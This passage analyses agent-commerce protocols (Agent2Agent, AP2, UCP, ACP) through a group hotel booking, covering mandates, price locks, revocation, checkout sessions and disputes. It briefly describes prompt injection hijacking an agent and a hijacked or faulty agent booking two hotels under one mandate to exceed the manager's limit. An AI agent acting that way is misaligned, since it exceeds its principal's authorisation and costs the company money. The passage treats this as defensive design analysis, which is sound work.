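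The automated check let through four false findings, so the result depends partly on Lotfi and colleagues' own review. They also built formal models for three of the 11 weaknesses, and a computer check confirmed that the rules allow each of the three. They reported the two most severe weaknesses to the project's maintainers and say they are working with its steering committee on changes to the specification.

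One of the 11 is about the skills listed on an agent card. The hotel writes its own list, and nobody has to verify it. A signed card can therefore show which hotel made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The hotel may not have 40 rooms, or it may often break its promises. A signature can still support a reputation, because a buyer that sees the same key again knows it is dealing with the same seller, but the protocol has no place to record how earlier deals went. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that third parties could vouch for skills through an extension, though they note that this would not cover how an agent behaves once it has the job.

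Another weakness is that each agent knows the identity only of the agent that contacted it directly. If the company books through a travel agency's agent, the hotel's agent cannot tell from the protocol's data which company is behind the request or whether that company authorised it. Under the Model Law, those facts could determine who has to pay the $6,000.

A server may also pause a task to ask for input or authorisation any number of times, and no pause has a time limit. Some freedom is useful because two agents may need several rounds to agree on a price, but delay can favour one side. Because the other hotels fill up by evening, a hotel's agent can improve its position by continuing to ask questions, without breaking any rule. The company's agent needs its own deadline, after which it books another hotel even if the first has not confirmed that the task is canceled.

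The company's agent can also delay the hotel by leaving a question unanswered while the hotel holds 40 rooms for the company. But the hotel's agent is the server, so it can end the wait by rejecting the task. The company's agent can only ask the hotel's agent to cancel.

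## The Agent Payments Protocol and its signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the price of a hotel room into a signed document and ties the payment to it, whereas Agent2Agent treats the price as text in a message. Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. AP2 covers authorisation and evidence, while a commerce protocol such as the Universal Commerce Protocol handles product listings and order changes. The long-term plans in version 0.1 included real-time negotiation between buying and selling agents, but version 0.2 does not define it.

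The design mainly protects the company from its own agent, whereas a binding offer would protect it from the hotel. Text in a web page or message can trick a language model into following an attacker's instructions, which is known as prompt injection. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker and limits what a hijacked one could buy.

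### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, divides the work among five roles:

| Role | Task | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the purchase and carries it out | The company's agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows a person what they are approving and obtains their consent | An approval screen on a manager's phone |
| Merchant | Provides and completes the checkout | The hotel |
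| Credential provider | Releases a means of payment for an approved purchase | The company's digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | The hotel's card processor |

The trusted surface must not use a language model. In every role, ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input has to check the signatures and limits. One company may fill several or all of the roles. If the shopping agent's provider also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, the hotel depends on that provider for most of the evidence that a person approved the purchase.

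### A purchase with the manager present

A manager at the company can approve the exact booking herself:

1. The two agents settle on 40 rooms, and the hotel signs a checkout that lists the rooms and the total of $6,000.
2. The company's agent drafts two documents from it. The checkout mandate authorises the purchase and goes to the hotel. The payment mandate authorises a $6,000 payment from a particular card and goes to the wallet, the hotel's processor and sometimes the card network.
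3. The trusted surface shows both drafts to the manager, who approves them, for example with her fingerprint. The surface then signs them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token, a code that stands in for the card number.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks the mandate against its own checkout and asks its processor to collect the money.
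6. The processor checks the payment mandate and returns a signed payment receipt, and the hotel returns a signed checkout receipt with an order number.

Both mandates are closed, meaning that each approves one exact purchase.

A hash ties the documents together. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. If *S* is the hotel's signed checkout, anyone who has it can compute

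*h* = H(*S*).

Both mandates contain *h*. If someone used the payment mandate with a different checkout for $8,000, the hash of that checkout would not match *h*. The wallet can check the link from *h* alone, so it receives the amount and the payee but does not need a list of what the company bought. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

AP2 describes two ways to sign for the manager. A bank or other issuer can give her a digital credential, which the trusted surface uses to sign once she approves. Alternatively, the agent's provider can sign with its own key after its trusted surface obtains her consent. If she later denies approving the booking, the provider's signature is probably weaker evidence against her, because it shows only that the provider vouched for her consent.

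### A purchase with the manager absent

Suppose the manager boards a flight at 14:30 and wants the agent to book without her. Before she leaves, she signs two open mandates. The open checkout mandate can name the acceptable hotels, the room types and the number of rooms. The open payment mandate can set a maximum amount and list the permitted payees and cards. Both contain the public key of the company's agent, so no other agent can use them.

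When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs closed mandates with its own private key and sends them with the open ones. The hotel checks the limits in the checkout mandate, and the wallet checks those in the payment mandate. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so an attacker cannot pair it with a different open mandate that has looser limits.

The scheme assumes a single shopping agent. If the company's agent hands the job to a travel agency's agent, version 0.2 has no rules for passing on the mandate. The specification describes such delegation as possible in principle but leaves it out of scope.

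Version 0.1 used other names for mandates, which still appear in writing about the protocol. A cart mandate recorded an exact purchase, much like today's closed checkout mandate. A payment mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. An intent mandate described in ordinary language what an absent user wanted. AP2's example was "cool red shoes in my size", with a separate field to require that the shoes be refundable. Version 0.2 instead uses constraints that code can check, but it defines none for refunds. A company that wants rooms it can cancel would have to list only item numbers for refundable rates or define its own constraint.

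The order of messages also changed in the buyer's favour. In version 0.1's sample flow, the agent sent the intent mandate to the merchant before the merchant quoted a price. In one example, a user tells the agent to buy concert tickets with a budget of $1,000. If the mandate includes that figure, a seller that reads it before quoting has less reason to ask for $700. AP2 even presented such disclosure as an opportunity, with an example in which a buyer signs a statement that they would pay 20% more for a jacket in green, and the merchant's agent responds with a higher price. In Fearon's terms, the buyer reveals private information, which makes a deal more likely but lets the seller take most of the gain. In version 0.2, the hotel signs its checkout at $150 a room before it receives any mandate.

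### What the hotel's signature promises

Under AP2, a merchant signs a checkout to signal that it will fulfil the order. Version 0.1 described the signature as a guarantee and required the merchant itself, not its agent, to give it. The signed checkout is the closest thing in AP2 to a binding offer.

AP2 does not specify how long the promise lasts. It leaves the contents of the checkout to the commerce protocol, and the example in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* contains a price, a shipping policy and a return policy but no expiry time. Mandates have an optional expiry field, but that limits the buyer's authorisation, not the seller's offer. The hotel could write "valid until 18:00" into the checkout it signs, but AP2 has no rule requiring it to honour that time.

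Another rule makes it easy for a merchant to withdraw an offer. Before accepting a checkout mandate, the merchant must check that the hash in it matches the latest checkout the merchant has signed. This stops an attacker from using a mandate in a different checkout session. But if another group offers $200 a room at 16:00, the hotel can sign a new checkout for the company at $200. If the company's agent then tries to accept at $150, the hash won't match and the hotel must reject the mandate. A commerce protocol could prevent this, for example by locking the price for the session. Otherwise, the company is left with the old checkout and a signed rejection, which are better evidence than Agent2Agent provides but lead to no penalty.

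The company is not committed until it sends its closed mandates, so its agent can collect signed checkouts from ten hotels and accept one. If the company accepts and then calls off its event at 17:30, it owes whatever the signed checkout specifies. The hotel could include a cancellation penalty of $1,500, like those Sandholm and Lesser proposed, and both sides' signatures would cover it. AP2 would not calculate or collect the penalty.

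### Revoking an open mandate

Suppose the manager signs an open mandate at 14:00 that is valid until 18:00, and the company cancels its event at 15:00, before the agent has booked anything. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes how a person grants a mandate, how an agent presents it and how others check it, but gives no procedure for revoking it. None of its four error codes indicates that the user has withdrawn a mandate. The hotel and the wallet could keep accepting the manager's mandate until 18:00 without breaking any of AP2's rules.

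The manager can tell the agent to stop. AP2 recommends that shopping agents notify users of activity and let them manage their active mandates. But this relies on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. If she signed on a trusted surface outside the agent's software, she might reasonably expect to cancel there. According to the documentation, this could make sense but is out of scope. She could also ask the wallet to block the card, but that would also stop every other purchase made with it.

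AP2 mainly relies on short mandate lifetimes to limit the damage. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the example mandates last an hour. That is long enough for a quick purchase but too short when hotels take all afternoon to answer. Developers could add revocation themselves, because a mandate may contain any field of the credential format that AP2 uses, including an optional status field that can point to a list of revoked credentials. AP2's own rules do not mention such a list, so a hotel might never check it.

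### One mandate and two hotels

An agent could also use one authorisation twice. Suppose the manager's open mandates accept either of two hotels, and each hotel offers 40 rooms for $6,000. A faulty or hijacked agent signs closed mandates for both. Each purchase is below the company's limit of $7,200, so both pass the check and the company buys 80 rooms for $12,000.

AP2 forbids this. Once a shopping agent has presented an open mandate, it may not present another until it has a receipt showing that the recipient rejected the first. But the rule binds the agent, and few others are in a position to notice a breach:

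| Party | What it sees | Can it detect the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Either hotel | Its own checkout mandate | No |
| Hotel's payment processor | Payments to the hotels it serves | Only if it serves both |
| Company's wallet | Payment mandates for the cards it holds | Yes, if both payments go through it |
| Card network | Mandates that wallets pass on to it | Perhaps, if both payments use that network |
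| Code that guards the agent's key | Every closed mandate before signing | Yes, if nobody has bypassed it |
| The company | Two charges on its statement | Only afterwards |

The wallet is the outside party best placed to catch overlapping mandates, because it has to check each payment mandate before it releases a token. AP2 allows wallets, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to. If the open payment mandate permits two cards from different wallets, each wallet may see only one of the two purchases. According to AP2, its constraints leave the worst-case loss "strictly bounded", but in this case the loss could be nearly twice the limit the manager signed unless someone tracks the combined spending.

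The rule also creates a problem for an honest agent. The first hotel must return a receipt once it has accepted or rejected the mandate, but it has no deadline for deciding. If it stays silent from 15:00 to 17:00, the agent cannot use the mandate at the second hotel during that time, and rooms there may sell out. Read literally, the specification also stops the agent from presenting any other open mandate. That can hardly be the intention, because AP2 lets users authorise repeated purchases, such as one a month, and a successful purchase never produces a rejection receipt. The documentation's narrower version forbids only overlapping closed mandates under the same open one. Under that reading, the manager could prepare a separate open mandate for each hotel, but then nothing would prevent the agent from booking both.

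### Calling the manager back

The hotel can require a person to decide. In version 0.1's concert example, the merchant finds three kinds of seat that fit the request and asks the user to choose. The merchant could instead sell the cheapest suitable tickets without asking. Version 0.2 standardizes this handoff. If the hotel or the wallet cannot tell whether a purchase meets the open mandate's limits, it returns an "unresolved_constraint" error. The agent may then take the exact checkout to the trusted surface, where the manager can approve it. A bank, wallet or merchant may also require an extra security check, such as a one-time code.

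The company can use the limits to create its own handoffs. If it wants a manager to approve anything above $5,000, it can set the maximum in the open payment mandate to $5,000. A $6,000 booking would then fail the wallet's check, and the agent would need a closed mandate from the manager. Agent2Agent has no equivalent mechanism.

AP2 does not pause deadlines or hold prices while the manager decides. If the hotel calls her back at 17:50 and her flight lands at 18:10, the open mandate may have expired and the hotel may have changed its price. She also sees only the contents of the mandates. If the hotel's agent threatens in a chat message to cancel the company's other bookings unless it pays more, the trusted surface will show the new price but not the threat. The limits restrict what such a threat can achieve in her absence. Her agent could give in and agree to $180 a room, but the wallet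 would reject a payment of $200.

### Evidence for disputes

Version 0.1 included a table of common disputes. *Protocol Deep Dive* (2026), a secondary report on that version, calls it an illustrative liability table. The introduction to the original table likewise promises to outline how liability could be allocated. But the table itself only lists evidence:

| What goes wrong | A hotel example | Evidence listed in version 0.1 |
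|---|---|---|
| The user buys something and then claims fraud | The manager approves the rooms and later denies it | Her signed cart or intent mandate |
| The agent picks the wrong item and the user approves it | She approves a booking for the wrong night | The signed cart mandate showing the error |
| The agent breaks the user's limits | It books 60 rooms instead of 40 | The intent mandate compared with the purchase |
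| The merchant does not deliver | The hotel lets the rooms to another group | The mandate and payment confirmation, with no proof of delivery |
| A thief takes over the user's account | The thief books rooms with the company's card | Login and signing data |
| Someone alters a message on its way | An attacker changes the booking details | The signatures |

The table has no column for the party that has to pay. AP2 stated that the table was not a binding contract and that each payment network would set its own liability rules. It is fairly clear who has to pay when a hotel takes the money and lets the rooms to someone else. It is much less clear when the agent books 60 rooms, because the company chose the agent, a developer built it, and the hotel or the wallet may have failed to check the limits. Version 0.1 said that responsibility should usually fall on a user, merchant or card issuer,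 and on an AI agent only if it had made a crucial decision wrongly. An agent has no money of its own, so holding it responsible would not settle which person or company pays.

The specification for version 0.2 has no such table. It sets out how to check the evidence instead:

1. Verify the checkout mandate by the same rules the merchant had to follow.
2. Recompute the hash of the signed checkout.
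3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to the closed checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate against the hash in the checkout mandate.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to the closed payment mandate.

If every step succeeds, the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw. The specification leaves out of scope how to resolve the dispute, how long the parties must keep their records, and how one party can get records from another. Both the shopping agent and the merchant may hold the checkout mandate. If the company's agent has lost its copy, the company may have to ask the hotel, its opponent in the dispute, for the mandate. The specification mentions that automated retrieval would be useful and that the hash in the payment mandate could serve as the key for a retrieval request, but version 0.2 does not define such a request.

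The checks also provide little evidence of whether the hotel kept its promise. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that for agent payments it must be possible to establish what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. All three concern the buyer's side. If 40 guests arrive and find no rooms, the company can use the mandates to prove that the hotel sold the rooms, but it needs other evidence to show that the hotel did not provide them.

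*ADRP* (2026), an individual's draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published without endorsing, proposes a dispute protocol on top of AP2. It argues that proof of what an agent did does not show that the agent did what its principal wanted. It cites figures from Kleros, an online arbitration service, in which about 40% of cases are about unclear terms rather than whether something happened. Cases from one arbitration service may not resemble hotel bookings, but the distinction still applies to AP2. Code can confirm that the agent bought 40 units of the item identified as "standard double", but not whether a room above a nightclub counts as one.

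### Checking the $180 limit

AP2 has a built-in constraint for the total amount of a payment. The schema requires amounts in cents, so the open payment mandate should express the company's $7,200 limit as a maximum of 720,000. The wallet accepts the payment if rooms are $150 each, for a total of 600,000, but refuses it if they are $200 each, for a total of 800,000.

The documentation's example of this constraint gives the amounts as 100.50 and 10.00, which look like dollars. A developer who copied that style and wrote 7,200.00 could set a limit of $72, and the wallet would block the booking. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a wallet that read 720,000 as dollars would enforce almost no limit.

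A limit on the total also works only if the number of rooms is fixed. AP2's constraint on items requires an exact quantity. If the company would take anything from 30 to 40 rooms, it would have to leave that constraint out, and $7,200 would then also buy 30 rooms at $240. To limit the price per room, a developer can use AP2's extension point for constraints, which requires three things:

| Required part | For a limit of $180 a room |
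|---|---|
| A unique type | A name such as "com.example.max_unit_price" |
| A schema, including which fields the agent may keep hidden when they are not needed | A currency and a maximum of 18,000 cents, both always visible |
| An evaluation algorithm | Pass if the currency matches and every room in the signed checkout costs no more than the maximum |

The check is simple, since 15,000 is below 18,000 and 20,000 is not. But room prices appear in the checkout, so this constraint would naturally go into the checkout mandate, which the hotel checks. The hotel has a reason to overlook a failed check because it gains from selling at $200. The company could later show that the sale broke the mandate, but the wallet would not have stopped the sale unless the total was also too high.

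The hotel would also learn the company's ceiling. After receiving a mandate for $150 a room with a limit of $180, it could reject the mandate and sign a new checkout at $179. The agent does not have to accept, but its limit is no longer secret, which weakens its bargaining position. A limit on the total is safer because it goes to the company's wallet, although a hotel that processes its own payments may see it too.

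Under AP2, a hotel whose software does not recognise the new constraint must treat it as failed, whereas an Agent2Agent server would normally ignore an extension it did not support. The manager's limit therefore cannot be ignored without notice if both sides follow the rules, but every hotel that has not adopted the constraint would have to reject the mandate or bring her back into the transaction.

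## The Universal Commerce Protocol and its checkout sessions

AP2 relies on a commerce protocol to define what a checkout contains and how long its price lasts. One such protocol is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google introduced in January 2026 and which supports AP2 as an optional extension. UCP calls the seller the "business" and the buying side the "platform", which can be an AI agent, an app or a company's purchasing software. The two sides can exchange messages through ordinary web requests or over Agent2Agent.

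UCP first covered shop purchases, and its rules for hotel bookings are still a draft. The hotel example therefore starts by treating the 40 rooms as 40 units of an ordinary product.

### Six states

A purchase takes place in a checkout session, which is a record that the seller keeps and the buyer's software can read and update. At 15:00 the company's agent opens a session by sending the product code for a room and the quantity, 40. The hotel replies with the price, the total, links to its terms and a status. UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines six statuses, and the hotel sets all of them:

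| Status | Meaning | What the company's side can do |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete | Information is missing or wrong | Supply or correct it |
| requires_escalation | A person has to provide something or approve the order | Send the buyer to the hotel's website |
| ready_for_complete | The hotel has everything it needs | Place the order |
| complete_in_progress | The hotel is processing the order | Wait, or try to cancel |
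| completed | The hotel has accepted the order | Follow the order in a separate record |
| canceled | The session is invalid or has expired | Start a new session |

The hotel must run its checkout sessions with ordinary code that always handles the same input the same way. A buyer's agent therefore cannot lower the checkout price through persuasion, even if it can persuade the hotel's agent to promise a lower one.

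A session expires six hours after it opens unless the hotel sets another time. The session in the example would last until 21:00, or until 18:00 if the hotel set it to match its offer. But UCP does not require the price to stay the same until then, so it does not supply the price lock that AP2 lacks. If another group offers $200 a room at 16:00, the hotel can return a new total of $8,000, report that the rooms are out of stock or declare the session invalid.

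The company's agent is also free to cancel at this stage without a penalty, and UCP recommends that sellers allow this in every state except completed and canceled. After the agent places the order, the company has to wait for the hotel to process it. Under a UCP draft from July 2026, the hotel must not include an order in its reply during processing, so the company has no order number to rely on until the status changes to completed.

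A completed session is immutable, so the hotel can no longer change $150 to $200 in it. If the company tries to cancel the session at 17:30, the hotel should return an error. The hotel must also email a confirmation, which gives the company its own copy. These rules don't prevent the hotel from renting the rooms to someone else.

### When a person has to decide

The status requires_escalation means that the checkout is being handed to a person, not that a conflict is getting worse. The hotel must give at least one of two reasons. The reason requires_buyer_input means that the checkout is incomplete because the hotel needs information that its software interface cannot collect. The reason requires_buyer_review means that the checkout is complete, but the buyer has to authorise it because of a regulation or the seller's policy, such as a rule about first purchases.

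UCP gives an example of a checkout with three problems. The phone number has the wrong format, the buyer has not selected a delivery window, and the seller requires additional verification for orders over $500. The agent should correct the phone number itself and update the session. Then it should send the buyer to the seller's website to choose a delivery window and complete the verification. If a hotel had the same $500 rule, the manager would have to complete the verification herself for a $6,000 booking, even if she had already authorised her agent to spend up to $7,200.

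To make the handoff, the hotel must provide a link, called continue_url, to the checkout on its own website. The link should preserve what the agent has already entered. The hotel can store this information on its server, which UCP recommends, or encode it in the link. If the hotel stores it on the server, the link usually stops working when the session expires, which may happen before the manager's flight lands.

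The hotel also controls the page she sees, whereas in AP2 someone other than the hotel can run the trusted surface. She can check the rooms, the total and the terms on the hotel's page, but she will probably not see what the two agents said to each other.

The company's agent can also start a handoff, since it may use the link at any time and sellers should provide one in every open session. The company could therefore program its agent to bring in a manager for anything above $5,000, which is difficult in Agent2Agent. UCP also prevents the agent from completing a purchase on its own if the total doesn't add up. If the rooms come to $6,000 and the hotel asks for $6,400 without listing a fee or tax to explain the difference, the agent should reject the checkout or ask the buyer to review it.

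In all these cases, the buyer only decides whether to go ahead with the purchase. Suppose the hotel's agent promised $150 a room in a chat message, but the checkout lists $200. The manager can pay $8,000 or abandon the purchase. She cannot use the handoff to claim the promised price, and nobody else checks whether the hotel made the promise.

A handoff may still expose a threat. UCP lets sellers attach free-text warnings, which the buyer's platform must display to the buyer. If the hotel put its threat to cancel the company's other bookings into a warning, the manager should see it. But a hotel that wanted the agent to give in without the manager knowing would send the threat in a chat message instead.

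### What UCP means by negotiation

In UCP, "negotiation" means working out which features both sides' software supports. A feature, such as checkout, is called a capability, and an extension adds something to one or more capabilities. The matching works as follows:

1. The hotel publishes a profile that lists its capabilities and extensions with their versions. The company's agent has a similar profile and sends its web address with every request.
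2. The hotel keeps only the entries that appear in both profiles.
3. For each of these, the hotel selects the latest version that both sides list. If they have no version in common, it drops the entry.
4. The hotel drops any extension that no longer has anything to extend, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to drop.

Suppose a group of hotels has written one extension for binding offers and another that adds withdrawal penalties to them. The match might turn out like this:

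| Capability or extension | Hotel's version | Company's version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 25 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | Active |
| AP2 mandates | 25 August 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Binding offers (invented) | 1 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Dropped, because the versions differ |
| Withdrawal penalties (invented) | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Dropped, because binding offers are gone |

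Both sides support binding offers and penalties in some form, but they end up with an ordinary checkout. The hotel returns an error only if no capability is left, and it can then include a link to its website, where a person can book. Otherwise, the purchase continues without the dropped extensions. The hotel must list the active capabilities in each response, so a careful agent can notice before paying that its offer is not binding. An Agent2Agent server can mark an extension as required, but the standard fields for a UCP capability include no such flag.

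Anyone can publish an extension without permission, but its name must match the web domain that hosts its technical definition. Only the owner of example.com, for instance, can publish an extension under that name. According to UCP, this proves who published an extension but doesn't establish that the publisher or the extension should be trusted.

### Can a buyer's agent make a counter-offer?

A buyer's agent cannot make a counter-offer in the basic checkout. In the April 2026 version of UCP, a buyer's request identifies each item by product code and quantity, and only the seller's reply has a price field. The company's agent can change which rooms, or how many, are in the session, and the hotel will price them again, but the agent has no field for proposing $140 a room. The main checkout fields in the August release do not include a counter-offer either.

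The agent can try to influence the price indirectly. One extension lets it enter discount codes. It can also describe what the buyer wants in a free-text field. UCP's example is "looking for a gift under $50". An agent could write that its budget is $140 a room, but the field is meant to help the seller make suitable recommendations, and the hotel does not have to lower its price.

UCP has stricter rules for claims about discounts. The company's agent may claim that the company belongs to the hotel's corporate programme, and the hotel may lower the price provisionally. Before the hotel can complete the order, it must verify the claim, or the agent must withdraw it. UCP leaves the form of proof to the parties. The verification requirement solves a small part of the problem Fearon described, because a false claim of membership brings no benefit if the hotel checks it properly. The hotel has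 no comparable way to check a claim about the most the company is willing to pay.

Two agents can haggle in Agent2Agent messages. If they settle on $145, the hotel can create a product code for that rate, and the company's agent can use the code in an ordinary checkout. The checkout session would then contain the agreed price but none of the offers that led to it. Developers could also write an extension with a field for a proposed price, but it would work only between parties that support the same version.

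### Sessions that require mandates

By default, an agent can prepare a purchase but cannot finish it. It must pass the session to a trusted interface that runs ordinary code, where a person reviews the details and places the order. The ready_for_complete status means that the buyer's software can send the final request, but the agent still needs that person's confirmation. The protocol probably requires this confirmation because the seller otherwise has little evidence of the buyer's consent.

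UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* removes this restriction because the hotel receives a signed mandate as evidence. If both profiles list the extension, the session becomes "Security Locked", and neither side may return to an ordinary checkout. The hotel must sign every checkout it sends, and the buyer's platform must verify the signature before showing the checkout to the user. The hotel must also reject any order without a mandate. Without the lock, a hijacked agent could try to evade the manager's spending limits by leaving out the mandate.

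The lock fixes the procedure, but the hotel can still raise the price after the manager has approved $150. This is because a mandate has to match the hotel's current checkout, as in AP2 itself.

The company does get better evidence, however. The hotel's signature covers the whole checkout except the field that holds AP2's data. If the hotel sets the session to expire at 18:00, it signs that time along with the price. The signature would also cover data from an active binding-offer extension, such as a promise to hold the price. The company could therefore prove what the hotel promised, but UCP does not specify a penalty for breaking the promise.

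UCP's data format may not enforce the signature. The text of the August release requires the hotel to include it, but the format tables mark both the signature and the buyer's mandate as optional. Software that validates a checkout only against those tables would accept it without a signature, and a developer who relies on them could mistake an unsigned checkout for a signed one. A developer who follows the text will catch the problem, because UCP has an error code for a missing signature.

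### Cancellations and refunds after a purchase

Once the session is complete, the hotel keeps a separate record of the order. It reports later changes as adjustments, which UCP's *Order Capability* describes as typically involving money. Each adjustment has a type, a time and a status (pending, completed or failed), and can include an amount and a reason. In one of UCP's sample orders, a buyer receives a full refund of $265.50 for a defective suitcase the day after delivery.

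Sellers can choose any name for an adjustment's type. The suggested types are refund, return, credit, price adjustment, dispute and cancellation. Google rejects updates that use any other type, according to its *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)*. A hotel selling through Google would therefore have to report a withdrawal penalty as one of these six types.

The seller also supplies the terms for returns and refunds. According to UCP's *Schema Reference*, a checkout can contain the policies that apply to its items or link to them. In a session with mandates, the hotel signs any policy that the checkout contains. If the checkout has only a link, the hotel signs the web address and can still change the page. Sellers may attach a copy of the original policies to the order, but they do not have to, so the company should save its own copy in case of a later dispute.

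Suppose the hotel's policy lets groups cancel for a fee of $1,500. The company calls off its event at 17:30 and expects $4,500 back. The hotel records a cancellation but pays no refund, because it believes the right to cancel ended at 17:00. The company's agent can read this record but has no standard way to contest it. The e-commerce company Shopify offers a version of the order capability for AI agents, *Order MCP*, whose only tool retrieves an order's current state. The hotel could label an adjustment "dispute", but the label does not start any procedure.

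To contest the refund within the protocol, the company's agent would need a message for making a claim, a place to attach the policy and the time it cancelled, a deadline for the hotel's answer, and someone other than the hotel who could decide the case and make the hotel pay. UCP's order records provide none of these, and the three statuses do not distinguish a refund that the hotel refuses from one that failed for technical reasons.

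The company should also keep every update it receives. Shopify's *Order webhooks* tells developers to treat the latest update as the truth about an order rather than reconstruct it from earlier ones. This is sensible for tracking a parcel, but in a dispute the earlier updates may show that the hotel promised a refund and later removed it. Since UCP offers no way to contest the hotel's decision, the company would have to complain to the hotel, ask its own bank to reverse the card payment or go to court.

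### The draft for hotel bookings

UCP's project merged its first draft for hotel bookings in September 2026. According to UCP's *Announcements* (2026), the draft covers real-time prices and availability, guest registration and complex payment schedules. It does not yet suit the company's booking because, according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first version covers only one room, though it may later be extended to several. Google plans to use the standard for hotel bookings in AI Mode, its conversational search service, over the coming months.

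Payment schedules could make it easier to charge for withdrawal. The August release of UCP added schedules with deposits and instalments, according to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*. If the company paid a $1,500 deposit and the hotel kept it when the company cancelled, the deposit would work like the buyer's penalty in a leveled commitment contract. But the hotel pays no deposit, so the company would have no equivalent security if the hotel withdrew.

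Google will also check the price and availability with the hotel again before it enables the final "Book" button. This protects travellers from paying for a room that is no longer available, but it also gives the hotel a last chance to change an earlier quote. The traveller must accept the hotel's terms, which apply to the booking, before the booking goes through. A hotel that wanted to bind itself to a price of $150 until 18:00 could put that promise in its terms, but a buyer's agent would have to find it in the text.

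## The Agentic Commerce Protocol and card network disputes

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) has a standard field for a quote's expiry time, where a hotel could enter 18:00. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the protocol in September 2025, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third creator. In November 2026, that page linked to specifications dated 17 April 2026, which appear to be the current version. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Changelog* (2025) doesn't help confirm this because it lists only the first release.

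### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

ACP's first use was Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some Etsy and Shopify sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Few sellers joined. Shopify's president told investors on 3 March 2026 that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. That month OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout and began sending buyers to retailers' own checkouts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform* reports that the first version had not been flexible enough for retailers. OpenAI kept ACP so that retailers could send product catalogues and promotions to ChatGPT.

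OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The card network then issues a payment token with its own security code and expiry date. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), these tokens work with existing checkouts, so a seller presumably does not need ACP to accept them. For now, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US can use the wallet, through dots, OpenAI's agent service.

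ACP's checkout rules remain available to other agents and sellers. Adyen, another payment company, documents how to use them.

### A quote with an expiry time

Like UCP, ACP organises a purchase as a session on the seller's server. The buyer's agent has five calls:

| Call | In the hotel case |
|---|---|
| Create | The company's agent asks for 40 rooms and receives a price |
| Retrieve | It checks the current price and status |
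| Update | It changes the number of rooms or other details |
| Complete | It sends a payment token, and the hotel charges the token and creates an order |
| Cancel | It abandons a session that it has not completed |

The hotel can give its quote an identifier and an expiry time of 18:00, separate from the expiry time of the session. But *Checkout*, the Agentic Commerce Protocol's reference for developers, does not require the hotel to hold the price until then. Each reply from the hotel carries the "latest authoritative checkout state", and one of the standard warnings is "price_change". If the other group offers $200 a room at 16:00, the hotel can answer the agent's next call with that warning and a total of $8,000. Adyen's version also lets sellers check price and stock one last time just before Adyen authorises the payment. The protocol therefore does not bind the hotel to the quoted total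 before completion, although German law might still hold a hotel in Munich to it.

The seller might not hold the rooms during the session either. ACP calls for agents to cancel abandoned sessions so that sellers can release inventory, which suggests that some sellers set goods aside, but the reference does not require them to.

It is unclear whether the company's agent can propose its own price. In the reference's sample call, the agent sends a product code and a quantity, but the data model gives each requested item a code, a name and a unit price, with no quantity. An agent could put $140 in the price field, but the reference leaves pricing entirely to the seller and does not specify how the hotel should treat a price that differs from the hotel's.

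The agent can leave a checkout session without penalty until the purchase is completed. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, sellers should accept a request to cancel any session that is not already completed or canceled. If the company calls off its event at 17:30, after its agent has completed the purchase, the hotel's server responds to a cancellation request with an error.

An agent that cancels may tell the seller why. ACP provides standard reasons, such as price sensitivity, shipping cost and comparison with other sellers, and a text field to summarize the "specific objection or negotiation gap". In one sample, the agent reports that the customer found the price higher than expected and compared three sites. Such a report could save the sale if the hotel responds with a lower price. But once hotels respond that way, every buyer's agent has a reason to complain about the price, so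 the complaint becomes as easy to ignore as the claims in Fearon's model that anyone can make without penalty.

### Limits on the payment token

To pay, the agent first obtains a token from a payment provider, a step called "Delegate Payment" in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The agent's side can limit the token's amount, currency, expiry time and merchant. For example, the company's token could allow one hotel to charge up to $6,000 until 18:00.

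The token's limit matters because the final request contains the token but no field for the total that the agent accepted. If a hotel quotes $6,000 and the agent sets the limit at its principal's ceiling of $7,200, the hotel could raise its total at the last moment and charge $1,200 more than it quoted. A limit of $6,000 prevents this, but it cannot make the hotel sell at that price.

If the company changes its mind before the hotel has charged the token, canceling the session may not be enough. The cancel call goes to the hotel, not the payment provider, so a dishonest or faulty hotel system might still hold a working token. The token's expiry time limits this risk, and until then the provider decides whether to honour the token. According to Stripe's *Adds the Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API to manage relationships* (2026), businesses can also terminate the agreements that permit them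 to issue and process Stripe's payment tokens. That would be an extreme way to stop one hotel booking, because it affects the whole relationship between two businesses.

Once the hotel has charged the token, revoking it achieves nothing. The company then needs a refund or a dispute.

### Approvals and order messages

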